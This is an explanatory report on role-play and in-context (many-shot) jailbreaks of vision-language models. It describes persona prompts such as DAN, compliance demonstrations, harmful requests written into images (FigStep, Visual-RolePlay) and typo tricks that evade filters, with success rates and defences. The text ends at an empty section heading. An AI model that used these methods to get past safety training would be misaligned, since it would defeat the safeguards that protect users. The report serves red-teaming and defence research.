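# Role-play and in-context jailbreaks of vision-language models, and whether aligning the image pathway resists them

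## How a vision-language model reads an image and learns to refuse

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to ask questions about photographs, charts and screenshots. Most developers also give the models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

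Two well-known jailbreaks were first used on text-only models. The user either gives the model a character to play or shows it examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With a vision-language model, the user can also put the character or the examples in an image. Some researchers have tried to restore refusals by changing how the model represents images internally. Whether that can work against these two jailbreaks depends on where the model combines images and text.

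### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a bicycle with a flat tyre and asks, "How do I fix this?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented this open model in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Newer models have long overtaken it, but it is a useful example because its design is simple and much jailbreak research used it.

The photograph goes first to the image encoder, a network that turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder takes the photograph at 336 × 336 pixels, divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector for each patch, or 576 in total. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) gives the same count. The projector, a small trained network, then maps each vector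 into the language model's input space, which also holds the vectors for words.

A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. LLaVA places the image vectors before the question's vectors, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. LLaVA's language model is Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. The smaller version has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state, partly through attention, which lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

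The question is about six tokens long, while the bicycle image takes up 576. In Vicuna, a token cannot attend to tokens that come after it, so the hidden states of the image tokens cannot depend on a question placed after them, but the question's tokens can draw on the image at every layer.

An image vector need not correspond to any word, but it is possible to look up which word lies nearest. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, did so by comparing each projected vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary:

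$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(W_{\text{proj}}\, f_{\text{vis}}(X),\; E_w\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{vis}}(X)$ is the encoder's output for image $X$, $W_{\text{proj}}$ is the projector, $E_w$ is the vector of token $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors match in direction. The test image contained a written harmful request. LLaVA could not transcribe it correctly, yet the nearest tokens included "illegal", "method" and "organ". This single example shows only that such fragments can pass through the encoder and projector, but a model may pick up the topic of a request even when it cannot transcribe the text.

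Other models follow much the same design but produce different numbers of image tokens. Google's Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). For an image of the same size, 896 × 896 pixels, the formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes extra projectors that take features from three depths of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. A defence that adjusted only the main projector's output would leave those additions unchanged. The term "image pathway" covers the encoder, the projectors, and the hidden states that image tokens produce inside the language model.

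### Refusals first, pictures later

Vicuna was already a chat model, with whatever refusals it had, before anyone connected an image encoder to it. The LLaVA developers first trained only the projector between the two, on 558,000 pictures with captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of questions and instructions, mostly about pictures. As Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, this kind of training includes few harmful examples and no separate safety stage, so the combined model inherits most of its refusals from the language model.

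Developers still build models this way. STEP3-VL-10B, for example, joins an encoder and a projector to Qwen3-8B, a ready-made text model (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026). One exception is Qwen3.5, which Alibaba trained natively on interleaved text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the inherited refusals survive the second stage. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, a text model with safety training, to process images using LLaVA's data, after automatic filters had removed unsafe text and images. The model then gave harmful answers to 54.4% of harmful text requests, up from 10.4%, and to 96.2% of harmful requests with pictures. Since the filters had removed the unsafe material they could detect, the loss of refusals seems to come from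 the retraining itself. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports a similar gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 26.5% of the unsafe prompts in one text-only test set, compared with 9.5% for the Vicuna model it was built on.

Xu and colleagues found much less damage to text safety. The three vision-language models they tested resisted harmful text at rates within three percentage points of their text-only originals, but almost never resisted pictures with the same content. Their test asked for descriptions of harmful material, while Lee and colleagues used a different text model and requests for harmful help, many deliberately disguised. How much text safety a model loses when it is adapted to read images probably depends on both the test and the model, but the two groups agree that safety is weaker for images than for text.

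Developers of newer models have responded to some extent. Ren and colleagues list Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL among the models that have begun to receive safety training after their parts are in place. Qwen3-VL's developers discarded question-and-answer pairs that might generate harmful content when they prepared about 1.2 million instruction samples. Evidence from Lee and colleagues suggests that such filtering does not by itself preserve a model's tendency to refuse.

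### Two things called alignment

Researchers use "alignment" for two different things. "Safety alignment" means getting a model to refuse harmful requests. "Vision-language alignment" means getting the vectors for a picture to resemble the vectors for text with the same meaning. The Qwen3-VL developers call their first training stage "Vision-Language Alignment", and in it they train only the projector, on captions, visual knowledge and text recognition. A model can complete this stage without seeing any examples of refusals. The argument in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) involves both senses, since it attributes a loss of "safety alignment" to a gap between the representations of text-only inputs and those with pictures.

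Because "alignment" can refer to two different things, this report uses separate terms. "Safety training" means training a model to refuse. "Representation alignment" means making a model's internal vectors for an image similar to those for text with the same meaning, or to another reference such as human brain responses, or finding that they are already similar.

A model can represent images the way it represents text without having learned to refuse, and the reverse is also possible. If a model maps a photograph of a knife onto exactly the vectors for a written description of that knife, but its text model never refused anything, it will not refuse the photograph either. Another model may reliably refuse harmful text but represent pictures so differently from text that nothing in them triggers a refusal. Defences based on representation alignment bring the second model's pictures closer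 to text, in the hope that the refusals it learned from text will then apply to them.

### Three attacks and where they enter

A harmless secret can show how the attacks differ, so our example is a library's AI assistant whose developers trained it never to reveal how a novel ends.

A role-play jailbreak asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction. For example, a reader might ask the assistant to speak as a gossipy neighbour who spoils every book, then ask how a book ends. An in-context jailbreak places demonstrations, which are examples of forbidden requests being answered, before the real request. The reader might invent five exchanges in which the assistant reveals the endings of other novels, then ask about a sixth. In a perturbation attack, a program optimises a picture's pixels to shift the encoder's output. The reader might upload a photograph of the book's cover, altered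 too slightly for a person to notice, and ask plainly for the ending.

Role-play and in-context jailbreaks are both prompt-level attacks: readable content carries them, in text or in a picture. The two routes into the model look like this:

```
picture  → image encoder → projector → image vectors ─┐


├→ language model → answer
question → tokenizer → lookup table → text vectors ───┘
```

| Attack | If it comes as text | If it comes as a picture |
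|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The character enters at the tokenizer and skips the encoder and projector | A drawn or written character enters at the encoder and reaches the language model as image vectors |
| In-context | The demonstrations enter at the tokenizer, ahead of the real request | Pictures that show or accompany the demonstrations enter at the encoder |
| Perturbation | Does not apply, because the attack needs pixels | The altered pixels enter at the encoder and shift its output, and the projector passes the shift on |

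Published classifications do not always separate the persuasive device from the route. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play under "template" attacks and puts in-context attacks in a separate class. Ren and colleagues sort attacks by how text and image share the harmful content, but they put one role-play attack with pictures in one class in the main text and a different class in the appendix. This is understandable, since a character can be presented by either route or both.

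The diagram leads to the central question of whether changing the image pathway can stop an attack whose persuasive part may be in the text.

Aligning the image pathway has fairly good prospects against a perturbation attack, because the perturbation has to pass through the encoder. A character in a picture passes through it too, but as readable content that the encoder is supposed to convey. Making the picture's vectors more like text may help the model recognise a harmful request, but it may also help the model interpret the character it is to play, and the same character in writing can jailbreak a text model. A typed character bypasses the encoder and projector, so a change to the image pathway can affect it only indirectly, when text tokens attend to the image's hidden states. Some defences also retrain the language model, which may change how it handles text, so a test has to establish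 which of the two changes produced any added resistance.

### What the success rates count

Researchers usually report attacks with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, a test set of 5,040 pairs of pictures and questions, define it for a set of requests $D$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } D \text{ that the model answers}}{|D|}$$

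The defence success rate is the share of harmful inputs to which the model gives no harmful answer. This and the attack success rate add up to 100% when they are measured on the same inputs with the same judge. Rates from different papers can seldom be added this way, because the inputs and judges differ. Xu and colleagues, for example, measured defence success on requests to describe harmful material, with Llama 2 7B as the judge.

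The choice of requests can greatly change the average attack success rate. On the *MM-SafetyBench* questions without pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average rate of 41%. The rate was about 5% for illegal activity but 92% for financial advice, because the benchmark counts financial advice without a disclaimer as unsafe. When the key phrase was written in a picture, the average rose to 72%, while the rate for illegal activity rose much more, to 79%.

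The judge is usually another language model. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), the judge receives the picture, the question and the answer, and returns a single label, safe or unsafe. Other studies search the answer for refusal phrases. Three engineers who checked GPT-4's verdicts for *MM-SafetyBench* found them on par with manual review. But the more recent *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods built on the same judge model and found that their agreement with human labels varied widely. Answers that did not refuse were the hardest to classify.

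A common error is to count every response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is vague or useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that existing evaluation methods considerably overstated success compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so its answers are poor.

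The opposite error is to count a model's failure to understand the picture as safety. *MM-SafetyBench* notes that IDEFICS had a low attack success rate because it produced irrelevant text, and adds a refusal rate to catch such cases. The judging rules in the split-image study count misreadings of the picture as "safe", which is reasonable for counting harmful answers but misleading when judging whether a defence works.

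Ren and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 Vision show how much the two errors can change a model's apparent safety. Across four test sets, 20% of its answers were full or partial refusals, 4% complied, and 76% did not engage with the request. Attacks succeed 80% of the time if everything except a refusal counts as a success, but the model is safe 96% of the time if everything except compliance counts as safe. Neither figure shows that the model mostly failed to follow the question. This matters for changes to the image pathway, because a change that only blurs what the model sees will also lower attack success.

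Even an accurate count of successful attacks does not measure how much harm the answers could do. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) reports attack success rates from 15% to 93.75% across nine models, but the model that gave the most detailed answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 58.5%.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. It is the easiest way to get a good safety score, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. One standard test asks harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, and counts how often the model refuses. When Lee and colleagues added a separate round of safety training to their vision-language model, the attack success rate fell to 0.7% on both text and pictures. But refusals of harmless text questions rose from 19.6% to 73.2%, and the score on one of three tests of ordinary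 visual ability fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Researchers should therefore report a defence's over-refusal rate alongside its attack success rate, and if the defence changes the image pathway, the harmless questions should include some with pictures.

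## Personas and examples as jailbreaks of text models, 2022 to 2024

Role-play and in-context jailbreaks both began as text prompts. Results from text-only models show how effective the attacks are without images, which fixes developers tried first, and how well those fixes worked.

### Characters that users passed around

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users soon began posting prompts that got past its refusals. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets up to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels. Amateurs shared many of these jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once.

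The study takes its title from the best-known of these prompts, "Do Anything Now", or DAN. The researchers' earliest copy dates from 8 January 2023. It instructs ChatGPT to become a character named DAN and repeatedly states that the usual rules do not apply to DAN. A later family of prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN family, and added other devices, such as a claim that the model was running in a special developer mode. Some popular jailbreaks used no character, so the study's success rates cover shared jailbreaks in general, not just role-play.

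Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, which makes role-play difficult to filter. For example, a library assistant could avoid revealing the endings of novels by refusing to speak as a gossipy neighbour, but it would then also refuse a reader who only wanted the opening hours in that voice.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They asked 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, repeating each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 test inputs. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer addressed the question, so a general description of the topic did not count.

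| Model | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because the models readily answered questions on some of the restricted topics. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying, and jailbreaks lowered that rate to 90%, partly because some characters declined anything outside their role. The effect of a jailbreak is clearer for illegal activity, where the model normally refused. Jailbreaks raised the answer rate there from 5% to 52%, and the most effective prompt reached 100%.

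People had written most of these prompts by hand. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated the work by having GPT-4 invent characters suited to each request and write the prompts that introduced them. They chose one request for each of 43 kinds of harmful content and collected 45 answers to each, or 1,935 per model. The share of GPT-4's answers with harmful content rose from 0.23% without a character to 42.5% with one. The same prompts raised the share from 0.23% to 35.9% for Vicuna-33B, and from 1.4% to 61.0% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

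The true rates were probably higher, because the automatic judge missed about a third of the harmful answers in a hand-labelled sample. But some requests were innocuous on their own, such as a question about how someone might spread their perspective widely. A model could answer that helpfully and harmlessly, and adding the character turned the answer into propaganda. The near-zero starting rates therefore include harmless answers as well as refusals, so the increase does not measure lost refusals alone.

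### Why a character can outweigh a refusal

The most influential explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper starts with how developers train a chat model, first to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, and then to follow instructions and behave safely. It proposes two ways the model's refusals could fail.

They called the first "competing objectives", where a prompt makes refusal conflict with what the model learned from pretraining and instruction training. In one test, they told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Instruction training rewards following harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after an enthusiastic opening. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 harmful requests, compared with two when the required opening was "Hello!" and one with no jailbreak. The numbers are small, but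 they suggest that the wording of the opening mattered.

The second, "mismatched generalisation", occurs when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. When the researchers wrote the harmful requests in Base64 and asked for answers in the same code, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, apparently because it could not understand the code.

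Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt classify DAN as a case of competing objectives. The prompt gives detailed instructions for playing the character, which the model is trained to follow. It also asks the model to begin each answer with the character's name. Once an answer has started in that voice, staying in character is more likely than a formal refusal. The harmful request remains in plain language, which safety training has probably covered, rather than in an unfamiliar code.

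Their role-play results complicate this account. A popular prompt known as AIM got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the harmful requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 97%, but Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. If such training can stop a known character, the prompt must have worked on the GPT models partly because their safety training had not covered it, which is mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives seem to better explain why role-play works at all, while gaps in safety training may determine which characters work on which model.

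Claude got a perfect score, but it also refused a harmless control question when the question came with the same role-play prompts. The training did not protect it from other methods, and at least one attack in the study succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

The placement of a role-play prompt also affected the results. GPT-4 gave no harmful answers when one such prompt was sent as a user message, but it answered 53% of the requests when researchers put the same prompt in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Shah and colleagues also put their characters in the system prompt for GPT-4 and Vicuna, so their results may not apply to an attacker who can only send chat messages.

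The researchers expected that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem of competing objectives. GPT-4's training method penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained version even while teaching it to refuse, so some tension between the two goals was part of the training. The researchers could test this explanation only from the outside, because the developers had not released the models or their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a "prominent hypothesis" and the causes of jailbreaks as insufficiently understood.

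### Patches and paraphrases

Shen and colleagues repeated their test of user-shared jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The average success rate was 68.5% in March and 67.1% in June, but only 10.3% in November. The success rate of the most effective prompts fell from 99.8% to 47.7%. The model answered restricted questions asked without a jailbreak prompt about as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently countered the jailbreak prompts without making the model more cautious overall.

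The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak prompt that had stopped working. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised such prompts. Changing the wording undid much of the improvement. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%. The safeguard therefore seems to have relied heavily on familiar wording, and a new persona could probably have got past it.

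The fall between March and November also shows how quickly these figures go out of date, so a success rate from 2023 is weak evidence of how a model from 2025 or 2026 would respond to the same character. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines whether attacks that a model resists one at a time can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already seen signs of this in 2023. Their strongest combination of simple techniques worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4, although each technique alone worked on half or fewer. This result supports testing role-play in combination with other attacks, but it does not show how often a character alone still works on the newest models.

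### Showing the model examples

An in-context jailbreak relies on in-context learning and does not require the model to play a character. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a model shown three book titles with their genres will usually supply the genre of a fourth title.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used this ability against safety training. (Their lead author, Zeming Wei, is not the Alexander Wei who led *Jailbroken*.) The attacker's prompt has the structure

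$$P_{\text{attack}} = [x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x]$$

where each $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is an answer that complies with it, $k$ is the number of demonstrations, and $x$ is the request that the attacker really wants answered. The demonstrations can be about unrelated subjects, because their purpose is to establish a pattern of compliance. The researchers explain the effect with a probabilistic model in which each demonstration makes harmful answers more likely than safe ones.

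They tested the attack on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and repeated it with three random selections of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | GPT-4 | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| 10 | 46% | 87% | 58% | 50% |
| 15 | 79% | 89% | – | 55% |
| 20 | 81% | – | – | – |

The blanks mark prompts that did not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-4 answered almost no requests after five demonstrations but most after fifteen, so a test with only five would have made it look safe. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, twenty demonstrations raised the share of requests GPT-4 answered from 11% to 65%.

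The same researchers also reversed the method to make a defence, in which the developer places one or two examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's message. They first tested it against strings of text that a program had optimised on other models to prevent refusals. Two examples reduced the attack success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2.

Other attacks were harder to stop. In one, called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the harmful request until the target answers. Two refusals reduced PAIR's success from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When a program optimised its text with the defence in place, the average success rate across three open models fell only from 65% to 40%. The defence had little effect on scores in ordinary language tasks, but those tests do not measure over-refusal. All four attacks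 in this part of the study used automated searches, so the results do not directly measure protection against a handwritten character.

Wei, Wang and colleagues then tested the attack and the defence together on Vicuna. When the prompt contained one harmful demonstration, adding two examples of refusal reduced the attack's success rate from 8% to 1%. With ten harmful demonstrations, two refusals reduced it from 87% to 56%, so the defence was much less effective when the attacker's examples greatly outnumbered the developer's.

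### Hundreds of examples

During 2023, context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in one model, enough for a prompt to hold hundreds of demonstrations. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 study led from Anthropic by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, tested attacks that used this space. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0 when the final request concerned topics such as violence or deception, but 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful answers did not level off as prompts grew to nearly 70,000 tokens.

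The demonstrations worked even when their subjects differed from that of the harmful request, provided they were varied. Examples drawn from every category except deception were about as effective at getting deceptive answers as examples of deception, but examples of discrimination alone were not. An attacker therefore does not need examples of the specific harmful content he wants.

Success followed a regular curve, which the researchers described with a power law:

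$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls towards zero as the answer becomes more certain. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast demonstrations increase the probability, and $K$ is a floor that more demonstrations cannot lower. If $K$ is zero, the relationship is a straight line on log-log axes, with its intercept set by $C$ and its steepness by $\alpha$.

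To illustrate with invented values, suppose that $K = 0$ and that all harmful answers behave like the average one. The first column of probabilities below uses $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the second doubles $C$, and the third halves $\alpha$ instead.

| Demonstrations | Original curve | Higher intercept | Gentler slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
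| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling $C$ makes the attack look almost impossible with a single demonstration, but an attacker can regain the original success rate by using four times as many demonstrations. Halving $\alpha$ has no effect at one demonstration but a large effect at a thousand. Reaching 61% would then take 65,536 demonstrations instead of 256. A defence meant to work for very long prompts therefore has to reduce $\alpha$ or raise the floor.

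Ordinary safety training mostly changed the intercept. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while they trained models on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Harmful answers to short prompts became less likely, but additional demonstrations remained about as effective as before. The researchers also trained models to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten demonstrations. In tests with up to 30, the intercept had again risen and the slope had hardly changed. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

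The likely reason is that the attack uses a model's general ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which developers want to keep. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, including answering trivia and logic questions. Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse at first, but it does not remove this ability. The explanation also fits their finding that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which learned faster from examples, needed fewer demonstrations for the attack to succeed. The evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect, because similar curves could have different causes.

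An attacker can also lower the intercept again by combining demonstrations with an attack that exploits competing objectives. When the researchers added an instruction to begin each answer agreeably, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tested. The combination can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

With 205 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, adding examples of refusals reduced the attack's success rate on deceptive requests only from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected the model's usefulness. Anthropic said it was still studying that trade-off, along with variations of the attack that might escape detection.

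## Role-play moved into the picture, 2024

Once a chat model can read pictures, an attacker can put the harmful part of a prompt in a picture instead of typing it. The earliest attacks of this kind did only that and used no role-play characters.

### Requests written in pictures

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) wrote harmful requests in pictures and typed only a harmless instruction to complete what the picture showed. Six open vision-language models answered an average of 82.5% of 500 such requests, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions plainly. People judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success if at least one of five attempts produced a harmful answer.

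The researchers also typed the full wording of the attack, including the part normally written in the picture. In a smaller test of 50 requests, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 60% of the typed versions and 92% of the pictured ones. For MiniGPT-4, an open model built here on Llama 2 Chat, the rates were 30% and 90%. The picture raised both models' rates, but it was much less effective without the typed instruction, when LLaVA answered 4% and MiniGPT-4 34%.

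In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu and colleagues found that writing a request's key phrase in a picture raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate by about 30 percentage points, while illustrating the phrase with a generated picture raised it by only four. On a smaller version of the benchmark, a typed reminder to refuse unsafe questions cut the model's attack success rate from 77% to 16%, but it helped other models less.

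### A character for the model to play

In *Visual-RolePlay* (May 2024), Ma, Luo and colleagues put a drawing and short written description of a character in the picture, along with the harmful question. The typed text only asks the model to answer as that character.

In the library example, a reader might upload a drawing of the gossipy neighbour. The image would also include a caption saying that she spoils novels and a question about how one ends. The reader would then type a request for the assistant to speak as the woman in the picture, without mentioning novels or endings.

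Asking a model to play a character shown in a picture can work against its refusals, just as asking it to play one described in text does. Role-play differs from confusing the user's words with the assistant's, because the model is still answering a user.

Moving the character into the picture also helps the attack get past filters that read only typed text. When Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, screened typed jailbreaks from an earlier benchmark, their success rates on four vision-language models fell from 28–66% to less than 7%. The typed part of Visual-RolePlay is a fixed instruction with no harmful content, so Llama Guard classified it as safe. A filter that also read the writing in the picture might catch the attack, but the researchers did not test one.

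The attack has two versions. One uses a character chosen to suit each question. The other uses a single character for every question, which saves the attacker work but requires a character that suits many subjects. To find one, the researchers tried candidates on one group of questions, kept the most successful, and tested it on questions they had set aside.

### Success rates with tailored characters

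Ma and colleagues tested the tailored version on four open models, using 400 questions from RedTeam-2K, a collection of 2,000 harmful questions in 16 categories. They also tested it on the same models and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, using 320 requests from HarmBench.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard classified the answer as harmful and a second language model rated it relevant to the request. They added the relevance check because the attacked models sometimes only repeated the question or described the character, and Llama Guard still marked those answers as harmful.

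The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Typed" attacks came with a blank picture.

| Model and test set | Plain request, typed | Plain request, pictured | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench attack | Role-play, typed | Role-play, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, RedTeam-2K | 7.8 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 24.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, RedTeam-2K | 5.0 | 9.3 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
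| OmniLMM-12B, RedTeam-2K | 19.0 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| InternVL-1.5, RedTeam-2K | 8.3 | 8.3 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6, HarmBench | 11.7 | 5.4 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 39.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, HarmBench | 1.9 | 8.2 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
| OmniLMM-12B, HarmBench | 30.6 | 13.3 | 23.7 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| InternVL-1.5, HarmBench | 11.4 | 22.1 | 30.9 | 8.5 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
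| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, HarmBench | 6.6 | 14.5 | 31.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Simple average | 11.3 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

Pictured role-play had the highest rate in eight of the nine rows. The paper reports that it led FigStep by an average of 9.8 points and the MM-SafetyBench attack by 14.3, but simple averages of the table give 8.8 and 14.6.

Gong and colleagues measured much lower success rates for Visual-RolePlay in a later comparison on MiniGPT-4, using 150 questions that the model never answered when they were typed plainly. The attack succeeded on 14% of questions about illegal activity, 2% about hate speech and 8% about malware. FigStep reached 82%, 38% and 86%, and a typed attack that wraps the request in nested fiction reached 52%, 22% and 54%. The comparison covered only one older model and was run by the team behind a competing attack, but it suggests that putting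 a fictional scenario in an image is not always more effective than typing it.

### How much the picture contributes

Plain requests succeeded about 11% of the time on average, whether they were typed or put in a picture. Role-play raised the rate by about 14 percentage points when typed and 22 when put in a picture. Some of that increase may have come from asking for a detailed answer, which the role-play prompts also did, rather than from the character.

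The eight-point difference between typed and pictured role-play comes mostly from Qwen-VL-Chat. Without that model, the average difference is four points. On the RedTeam-2K questions, OmniLMM and InternVL answered both versions almost equally often, and on HarmBench, InternVL answered more often when the character was typed.

Qwen-VL-Chat answered only 2.5% of the RedTeam-2K questions when the role-play character was given in text, but 29.5% when it was given in an image. The model may have learned to refuse role-play characters in text without extending those refusals to images, a gap that representation alignment is meant to close. However, it answered many other text jailbreaks, so the blank image or the wording of this particular prompt may also have confused it.

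The comparison cannot isolate the character's effect either, because the researchers moved both the character and the request into the picture and added a drawing.

To find out which parts of the picture mattered, they removed the drawing or the description, or replaced one of them with that of a harmless person. They ran this test on RedTeam-2K and kept the harmful request in the picture throughout.

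| Picture contents besides the request | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL-Chat | OmniLMM-12B | InternVL-1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drawing and description | 38.0 | 29.5 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Harmful drawing only | 32.8 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| Harmful description only | 27.5 | 19.3 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 23.4 |
| Harmful drawing, harmless description | 30.0 | 21.8 | 30.0 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
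| Harmless drawing, harmful description | 18.3 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 16.6 |

All four models answered less often when a harmless drawing accompanied the harmful description than when there was no drawing. InternVL's answer rate, for instance, fell from 19% to about 10%. The models must have picked up something about the kind of person in the drawing, and that information could only have reached them through the image encoder.

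With 400 questions, chance alone could move a rate by four or five points in either direction, so small differences mean little here. OmniLMM's rate for the complete attack is 31.3% in this test but 28.5% in the main results.

The test shows that the drawing and description both contribute when the attack is delivered as a picture, but not that the attack needs a picture. Every version included the typed instruction to play the character, and none combined a harmless drawing with a harmless description, so the test does not measure how much the instruction achieves without a harmful character. No version kept only the character or only the request in the picture and typed the other.

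Role-play also strengthened the earlier attacks. Adding a character to FigStep raised its average success rate on the four open models from 20% to 24%, and adding one to the MM-SafetyBench attack raised it from 17% to 25%. The FigStep combination succeeded less often than Visual-RolePlay alone on every model, so combining two attacks does not necessarily add their strengths.

### One character on several models

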